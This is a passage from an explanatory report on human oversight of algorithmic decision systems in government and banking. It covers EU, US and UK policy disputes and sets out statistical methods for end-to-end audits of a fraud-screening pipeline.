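| Such existing systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The 2030 deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems appears in a paragraph about systems introduced before the rules start, so a benefits office that buys a new fraud model in 2028 should not expect two extra years to comply. Cooley, however, gives 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

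### "A principal basis" in American policy

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires American federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a way for affected people to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards.

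In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using human review to avoid the high-impact label. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity. Froude argues that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it, so an agent's approval does not show that the AI was unimportant to the decision. DHS's inventory of AI uses lists several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but DHS has classified otherwise.

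The policy's wording supports much of this criticism. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and the AI's output can be one even if a human's judgment is another. In Froude's summary, DHS's reason for several tools was that it did not fully rely on their outputs. If that summary is accurate, DHS applied too strict a test, because an output can be a principal basis without being the only one.

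But Froude's broader argument goes too far. If an output counted as a principal basis whenever it influenced a person's thinking, nearly every tool that informs an important decision would be high-impact, and the word "principal" would have no effect. People also defer to machines much more in some tasks than in others.

The department gives a different defence in the inventory's entry on surveillance towers. These towers, made by Anduril, watch the border, detect people, vehicles and animals, and alert agents when they find a likely person. The department says they are not high-impact because the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" it has learned to recognise. This defence is similar to the EU's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, since it is based on how little the software does. The department does not mention human review in it.

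Whether the defence works depends on the decision in question. Agents who arrest someone can rely on what they see and learn when they arrive. The decision to send them may rest almost entirely on the alert, because nobody can watch the whole border. Froude argues that even an encounter with armed agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights. DHS could help show how much the decision to send agents depends on alerts by publishing how often agents respond to one and how often they go out without one. Human review of alerts also does not catch people the towers miss, which matters if someone is lost in the desert.

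### What "directly" leaves out

In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many benefit claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023. He also asked what proportion were upheld and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. Lilian Greenwood answered on 22 October, without giving any of the figures, that DWP did not use AI or machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

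Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The department said staff would make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true. A review checks whether a claim is correct, which is different from a fraud investigation. If the model suggests a claim, an employee selects it, and the reviewer later suspects fraud, a person has made the referral. The test may also have started after the October answer. But a claimant whom the model picked out could still end up under investigation, and nobody would count the case as an AI referral. The figures Spencer requested would be most useful for such indirect referrals, since they could show whether the model sends some groups to review more often without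 good reason.

The department has drawn fine distinctions before. In December 2024, a minister told MPs that "algorithm driven risk scoring" played no part in choosing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, from the Child Poverty Action Group, describes the use of automation and data matching to identify cases for these reviews. Both accounts can be true, because matching two sets of records need not involve a score. In a 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the department said that it did not use the term "algorithmic fraud detection tool". It added that a machine-learning model was screening requests for Universal Credit advances and was about three times as good as a control group at identifying high-risk requests.

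The department has described that model's savings as direct, even though staff made every decision to reject a request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, said the model had "directly saved" less than £5 million over three years. The model identified around 7,000 requests that staff then reviewed and rejected. By the same standard, a claim that staff reviewed on a model's advice and then referred for investigation could count as a direct referral.

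SCHUFA's test would not give a clear answer either. According to CPAG, the department expected the reviews to find errors in about 30% of claims. If the new model performed similarly, most of the people it selected would keep their benefit unchanged, so its selection would not determine the outcome the way a low credit score does. But they would still have to go through a review, and some might struggle to produce the documents in time.

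### Whether oversight rules protect weak systems

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes and correcting its biases. Second, the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable, so agencies adopt software they could not justify on its own. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error, as Elish had warned.

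Green therefore wants to shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that any planned human oversight works in practice. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system. Under this proposal, the Home Office would need evidence that caseworkers notice omissions in AI summaries before it could cite their judgment as a safeguard.

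One could object that fallible reviewers can still prevent a great deal of harm, especially if they have evidence that the software lacks. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could present evidence that its reviewers help. Institutional approval can also make weak systems seem legitimate, which is a harder problem. A cross-government board approved HMRC's use of travel data after a pilot, and HMRC then removed an important check without telling the board. Approval before launch protects people only if the agency must go back to the approving body when it changes the process.

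The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that people often fail to correct machines, but point out that a person may be involved for other reasons, such as to explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down or accept responsibility for the result. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend and to give the person what it requires. Someone who hears a claimant's objection needs the authority to change the decision, and someone who checks software for mistakes needs enough time and information to find them. The law has good reason not to create a role that consists only of taking the blame, since someone could fill it without any authority, time or information.

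## How to audit a whole pipeline

To produce the evidence Green wants, agencies would have to run an end-to-end audit, which measures what the whole pipeline does to the cases that enter it, including those it discards. Some parts of the audit take almost no extra work, while others require thousands of extra reviews.

### What stage-by-stage reports leave out

In the million-payment example, the bank could truthfully report that each stage catches at least 80% of the frauds that reach it, even though the pipeline misses 352 of the 1,000. Without an audit, the bank could not calculate the software's sensitivity, because it does not know about the 100 frauds the software cleared. If it judged the software by the 648 frauds found at the end, the software would appear to have caught every fraud.

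Reports on single stages also miss faults between stages, such as the coding error that stopped 29% of women's images from reaching the AI in a Scottish screening study. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying one. Some audits presented as covering a system, including one of software that recognises skin cancer, had tested only the model.

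Testing each stage can still help locate a problem. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos and looked for differences between languages at three points. At the final decision, the largest gap in false alarms was between English clips (4 of 46 harmless clips flagged) and clips whose language the software could not identify (2 of 12). With so few clips, that gap could easily be chance. Earlier in the pipeline, they could use every clip, not just the harmless ones, and they found that a limit on text length cut off significantly more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones.

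That finding identifies something to fix, but it does not explain the gap in decisions, which involved different groups. Losing text may not have changed any verdict. An audit needs to test the final outcome to measure harm and the individual stages to find its cause.

### One identifier from start to finish

An organisation should give each case one identifier that stays with it through every stage, every outside body and any appeal. It can then publish how many cases left the pipeline at each point:

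| Outcome | Payments |
|---|---|
| Software clears the payment | 949,150 |
| Analyst clears it | 45,135 |
| Senior officer clears it | 4,567 |
| Bank freezes the account | 1,148 |
| Total | 1,000,000 |

If the total is less than the number of payments received, some are unaccounted for. The bank should also count payments the software could not process, cases still undecided and freezes it later reversed. All this takes little work once the stages share an identifier. Linking records across organisations makes a leak more damaging, however, so the identifier should not be a name or an account number.

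An auditor cannot tell from counts whether any decision was right. Counts can also stay steady while the pipeline changes, as HMRC's did when its search period grew longer.

### Sampling what the software cleared

The only direct way to find out what the software misses is to investigate some of the payments it cleared. Among the 949,150 discards, 100 are fraudulent, or about one in 9,500. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them is:

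(1 − 100 / 949,150)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 73%

The bank would learn very little from finding no fraud in the sample. Under the "rule of three", if a random sample of n cases contains no true case, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 / n. For 3,000 payments that is 0.1%, or about 950 missed frauds. Since the software flagged 900 frauds, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% to 100%.

Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents have long sampled the ones it rejects. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate a percentage to within two percentage points. Two points of the bank's discards would be about 19,000 payments, or 19 times the number of frauds in the whole pipeline. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the better practice of sampling both the selected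 and the rejected documents and reporting a range for sensitivity.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes the same problem at Facebook, with posts that automatic filters had left up. For some rules, reviewers found no violations on many days, so the researchers reported an upper limit instead of a misleading zero.

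Auditors can get more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, which is usually just below the software's threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the discards into bands by the software's score.
2. Draw a random sample from every band, with a larger share from those near the threshold.
3. Investigate every sampled payment in the same way.
4. Multiply the frauds found in each band by the number of payments that each sampled one represents, then add up the bands.

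Suppose 80 of the 100 missed frauds are among the 50,000 highest-scoring discards. The table compares two ways to allocate 3,000 checks. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true number.

| | Simple random sample | Half near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Checks among the top 50,000 | about 158 | 1,500 |
| Checks among the other 899,150 | about 2,842 | 1,500 |
| Chance of finding any fraud | 27% | 91% |
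| Standard error of the estimated misses | 178 | 121 |

In the second design, each fraud found near the threshold represents about 33 payments. If the bank found two there and none elsewhere, it would estimate 67 missed frauds. Without the reweighting in step 4, it would treat two frauds in 3,000 checks as typical of all discards and estimate 633.

Even with this improvement, if 1,500 checks in the lower band turn up nothing, that band could hold about 1,800 frauds by the rule of three. Sampling near the threshold reveals frauds that the software scored as slightly suspicious, but only a large sample of low-scoring cases can reveal a kind of fraud that it does not detect at all.

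Published results show similar gains and limits. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a program that finds remarks about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Checking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands gave a sensitivity estimate with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) sampled from bands and favored suspicious scores within each band. This was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on one set of images with 1% errors, but on another set it did worse than favoring suspicious scores without bands.

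Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs such an audit daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform samples what users saw, favouring items with many views and high risk scores, then reweights the results. Using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. In simulations, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but relying on them much more heavily made it nearly three times wider. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the estimate became more uncertain but stayed almost unbiased.

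Mistakes by the auditors matter more than one might expect. If they wrongly label one innocent payment in 1,000 as fraud, a random sample of 3,000 discards will yield about three false discoveries and 0.3 real ones. The bank would then estimate about 1,000 misses instead of 100. Dobi and colleagues describe a correction based on the labeller's own error rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

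The formula needs a very precise false-positive rate when true cases are this rare. For the bank, it would be safer to confirm every apparent fraud with independent evidence, such as a call to the customer.

A bank with a small budget should audit the analyst's discards first. One in 250 is fraudulent, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 12 frauds. Sampling these discards is cheaper than sampling the software's, and the analyst misses more frauds than the software does.

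### Correcting for who was checked

An organisation that has not drawn a random sample may still know the truth about a few discards, for example because a doctor ordered a biopsy despite a normal scan. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for such data in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients:

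| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsies that found cancer | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50 / 75 ≈ 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5 / 40 = 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan had flagged 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that the unchecked patients in each row had cancer as often as the checked ones. With this correction, the scan found an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%, because healthy people with normal scans seldom have biopsies. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* describes an extension of the method to several screening tests.

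The calculation is easy, but its result depends heavily on a handful of discovered misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered that to 70%.

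The method's assumption is also often doubtful. If doctors ordered biopsies after normal scans mainly for patients with a lump, those patients probably had cancer more often than other patients with normal scans, and the correction would make the scan look worse than it is. Checking a random sample of discards avoids this problem.

Auditors must also apply the same standard to flagged and cleared cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that sensitivity and specificity look too high when patients with positive results get the best available test and the others get a weaker one. A bank would make this mistake if it interviewed every customer it flagged but only glanced at the accounts of those it cleared.

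### Planting cases with known answers

Test cases solve the problem of rare targets, since the auditor decides how many to add. Many airports add stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags, and the system tells the security officer afterwards which images were tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images. In the EU, officers who score below a minimum must retrain.

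When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% looked wrong or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Officers might learn to recognize the test images rather than the weapons. But even if officers had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones.

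British breast screening tests its readers separately from their daily work, in a compulsory scheme called PERFORMS. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that readers judge 60 difficult cases twice a year. After an optional set aimed at unnecessary recalls, readers had a significantly lower recall rate in the next test, but there was no comparison group. PERFORMS cases can also be used to compare software directly with people. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, which an AI company funded, a program read 600 of these cases that human readers had already judged.

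Such tests are better at ranking readers than at measuring how often they err at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with their real-life screening results. Readers who did well on both sensitivity and specificity at work had higher test scores than those who did badly on both. But the five radiologists in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, a laboratory study, knew that no real patient would return for more tests. When free to choose how many cases to recall, they recalled between 18.5% and 34%, compared with a usual clinical target of 10%.

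Auditors can also send a test case through every stage. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invents people and applies for benefits in their names. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that all four fictitious applicants obtained subsidised health insurance for 2024. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of 20 in the next round still had coverage in September 2025. Fictitious applications can therefore pass all the checks, but GAO cautions that the results do not show how many real enrollees are fraudulent.

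The bank could plant 400 invented frauds and estimate the whole pipeline's sensitivity to them within about five percentage points. It should spread them over a year, because planting them all in one month would put 40% more frauds than usual in the analyst's queue, which might make the analyst more alert. The bank should also plant unusual but innocent payments, because invented frauds reveal only misses.

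### Hiding the flag from some reviewers

An audit can measure how much reviewers rely on a flag by hiding it from a random half of them. At the bank, both halves would receive the same mixture of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 cleared payments, so that a payment's presence in the queue would no longer reveal whether the software had flagged it.

Since about 98% of the flagged payments are legitimate, the bank can compare the groups without finding out which payments are fraudulent. If analysts who cannot see the flag escalate 10% of these payments and those who can see it escalate 15%, nearly all of the extra cases are false alarms. Groups of this size give the bank a good chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points. The samples contain too few frauds to test whether analysts overlook fraud when the flag is missing, so the bank would have to add known frauds and label some of them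 as cleared.

The test requires little beyond the 2,000 cleared payments, half in each group, but analysts may behave differently if they realise it is an experiment. It also cannot detect errors that two reviewers share because some cases are hard for both.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much AI and human errors can overlap. The researchers ran an AI model on 114,229 old mammograms that radiologists had read without it. At one threshold, the AI would have cleared 223 of the 864 cancers, and the radiologists had missed 148. If these errors had been independent, both would have missed about 38 of the same cancers, but the actual number was 82. They also shared 3,373 false alarms among healthy women, compared with about 2,300 expected. Because the radiologists never saw the AI's results,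 hiding those results could not have prevented any of this overlap.

### Letting some cases skip a stage

To find out what a stage contributes, an organisation can let a random share of cases skip it. Suppose 1,000 payments flagged by the software go straight to the senior officer, mixed into the normal queue. At the rates in the example, the officer would approve freezes for about 16 fraudsters and 98 innocent customers. With the analyst in place, the same 1,000 payments would lead to about 13 correct freezes and 10 wrong ones. The analyst's review would prevent about 88 wrong freezes but let through about three frauds that the officer would have caught. The bank could not learn this from either person's accuracy figure. During the test, the bank should record the officer's decisions but not carry them out until an analyst has checked them, because otherwise the experiment would harm customers.

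New software can run alongside the existing process before its results affect any decisions. This produces the kind of data that Bernstein and colleagues used to separate gross from net misses. Their AI would have removed 75% of the radiologists' caseload and cleared 223 cancers, but the radiologists had missed 82 of those, so the net loss would have been 141 cancers. At a more cautious threshold, the AI would have removed 36% of the caseload, with a net loss of 30.

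A silent test cannot show how people will adapt. For example, radiologists with fewer images to read might find cancers they would otherwise have missed. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that finding 30% of the cancers they had missed among the remaining images would offset the whole loss at the cautious threshold. But the 30% is hypothetical, and only a live trial could measure the real figure.

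The strongest design randomly assigns cases to complete pipelines, as MASAI did with women's mammograms. If HMRC had kept its early check of tax records for a random half of claimants, it could have learned what the check contributed. In such a trial, the bank would need about 1,400 frauds in each group, or 2.7 million payments in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 65% to 70%. Different analysts should staff the two pipelines, since habits learned in one could carry over to the other.

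### Waiting for the outcome

Some misses come to light after screening, as with interval cancers in breast screening and frauds, which customers often report to their bank. Matching these events to the original case identifiers takes little work and covers every discarded case instead of a sample. An organisation must set the follow-up period in advance, because early totals leave out the misses that take longest to appear.

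Complaints alone give too low a count, since some customers never notice a fraud. A random sample can show how many they overlook. Suppose customers report 60 frauds among the payments the software cleared. The bank finds 20 frauds in its random samples of those payments, and customers had reported 12 of them, or 60%. If that rate holds for all cleared payments, the software missed about 100 frauds. Because the estimate rests on only 20 frauds, the plausible range is about 74 to 167, which is still much narrower than 3,000 random checks could give.

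Outcomes are less informative about false alarms because, as with refused visas, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### An owner, a record and a new test after every change

One named person should be responsible for the whole pipeline, including the parts that suppliers or other agencies run, and should have the authority to act on audit findings and stop the pipeline. New York's rule for banks comes close to this. Judging by the headings in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, it requires the board or a senior officer to confirm each year that the bank's transaction monitoring complies. At Standard Chartered (2017), the financial crime compliance department "owned" both monitoring and screening and signed for them. The bank also wanted managers elsewhere to "share accountability", which could blur responsibility again. A signatory who cannot change the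 software or the staffing would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

Under the same rule, banks must set out who decides what happens to each alert and how they record the decision, according to WilmerHale (2016). A useful record includes the evidence the reviewer saw, the facts that decided the case and the earlier stage's conclusion. Written reasons can be rationalisations, so the system should also log which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

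An audit describes the pipeline as it was on the day of the test. New York's rule, as published by Justia, calls for "end-to-end, pre-and post-implementation testing" of monitoring programmes. The Central Bank of the UAE's guidance in *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* suggests raising and lowering alert thresholds in a test environment to see what each setting would catch. When Pinterest updates the model that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions together and checks that the estimates agree.

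HMRC should have retested its pipeline after each change to its staff, form and checks, just as an owner should after a software change. The owner can keep a fixed set of past cases with known answers and run it through the old and new versions of the pipeline. The set should include recent cases, because fraud and the innocent payments that resemble it both change over time.

Appeals should go to someone who has not seen the first result. That person would judge the evidence and record a verdict before reading the original reasons, which they need in order to consider the appellant's reply. The bank should send a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed through the same process. It can use this sample to estimate the error rate, which it can't do from overturn rates.

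### What existing frameworks cover

In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the best-known framework, in which companies audit their own AI in five steps: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They called it end-to-end because it covers a system's development from its first plans to its release, but an auditor could complete all five steps without following a single case through the people who later act on the software's output.

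Davis and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Jakob Mökander and colleagues with separate audits of the company that provides a model, the model itself and the product that uses it. Davis and colleagues also borrow a rule from aviation, where auditors test a requirement at the level at which it applies. By that rule, a claim about a whole pipeline needs evidence from the whole pipeline. Only 6.9% of the documents they reviewed included an assessment of whether anyone had clear authority over decisions, and the word "auditor" appeared in fewer than half. Subasi and Chudziak offer a more practical method, a set of statistical tests that an outsider can run on logged decisions, correct labels and the features the model extracts. These tests cover the pipeline only up to the software's verdict.

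The closest match to an end-to-end audit comes from welfare administration. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that American states must check a random monthly sample of households that receive food benefits. State auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and gather new information to work out the correct payment. They count underpayments as well as overpayments and measure the final result, regardless of which person or program caused an error.

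This system samples only recipients, so eligible families whom the state turned away need a separate sample. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. That gives them a strong reason to prevent errors, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme instead. States also have a reason to want lenient audits, because their own auditors' findings determine how much they pay.

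### Burdens, doubtful answers and tests that change behaviour

Sampling discards means investigating people whom nobody suspects. Checking a payment may take a few minutes using records the bank already holds, but a second benefit interview takes up a family's time and may frighten them. A random sample at least spreads the burden evenly, whereas ordinary investigations fall repeatedly on groups that a model already rates as high-risk. The organisation should not suspend anything while it checks, and should contact people only if the records leave real doubt.

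The organization running the audit also has to decide what to do when it uncovers a true case. Pinterest uses its audit labels only for measurement, not to remove content. A bank that finds a fraud probably cannot ignore it, and may have to report it. A few customers may then face enforcement because the audit happened to select them, and customers should know this can happen.

Often nobody can establish whether a payment was fraudulent. Suppose auditors check 3,000 of the analyst's discards, confirm 12 frauds and cannot resolve another 30. Each sampled payment represents 15 discards, so the analyst missed somewhere between 180 and 630 frauds. The bank should publish the whole range, because leaving out the unresolved cases would make the result look far more certain than it is.

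In most asylum cases, no later event will show whether the decision was right. The best available standard is the judgment of a panel that reads the full file without seeing the first decision. This measures how often the panel disagrees with the first decision, which is not necessarily how often that decision was wrong. For visas, the Home Office could run a better test by admitting a random share of the applicants it would narrowly have refused and counting how many overstay. Ministers might find this hard to defend, although the number admitted could be small.

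Known test cases change behaviour. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and the T appeared in 10% of the real trials. When the researchers added 50 test trials with feedback to 250 real ones, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the test trials.

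This is good for security but bad for measurement. A bank that plants only stolen-card payments may make its analysts better at spotting stolen cards, then wrongly conclude that they are good at spotting fraud in general. The bank should vary the planted cases, include new types of fraud, and compare the results with those from a sample of real payments that the pipeline discarded.

### A plan for the million payments

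Suppose the bank screens the million payments in one month. It audits one randomly chosen month each year and repeats the relevant parts of the audit after any major change. The expected results use the rates in the example and assume that 80 of the software's 100 misses are among the 50,000 discards nearest the threshold.

| Part of the audit | Sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts at every handover | All 1,000,000 | Totals that match |
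| Software's discards nearest the threshold | 5,000 of 50,000 | 8 frauds, each representing 10 |
| Software's other discards | 15,000 of 899,150 | None or one; finding none would limit the misses here to about 180 |
| Analyst's discards | 3,000 of 45,135 | 12 frauds, each representing 15 |
| Officer's discards | 1,000 of 4,567 | 16 frauds, each representing 4.6 |
| Frozen accounts, appealed or not | All 1,148 | About 500 innocent customers |
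| Hidden flags | 2,000 payments in each of two groups, plus 200 known frauds in each | The effect of seeing the software's verdict |
| Payments that skip the analyst | 1,000 flagged payments | What the analyst adds |
| Invented frauds | 400, spread over the year | Sensitivity to known types, within about 5 points |
| Complaints and other later evidence | All 1,000,000, for 12 months | Misses that the samples did not reach |

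Together, the samples of discards would put the pipeline's sensitivity between roughly 57% and 75%, around the true value of 65%. That range assumes the auditors recognise every fraud they see. The bank should test this assumption by hiding another 200 known frauds in the audit samples. It should also confirm every apparent fraud independently, because a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce 20 false discoveries among the 20,000 software discards, which would contain only about eight real frauds.

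At ten minutes each, checking the 24,000 discards and the frozen accounts would take about 4,200 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. The analysts' ordinary reviews take about 51,000 hours a year at five minutes per flag, so this main part of the audit would add around 8%. A bank with time for only 3,000 checks might review 2,000 of the analysts' discards and 1,000 of the software's discards nearest the threshold. It could expect to find nine or ten frauds, but would have to rely on complaints to find any among the 899,150 payments with low scores.

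The owner should decide before the audit which results would require action. The bank might commit to hiding the software's verdict from all analysts if seeing it raises the share of flags they pass on by more than five percentage points. It might also commit to suspending freezes if more than half of the frozen accounts belong to innocent customers. In the example, that share is 44%.
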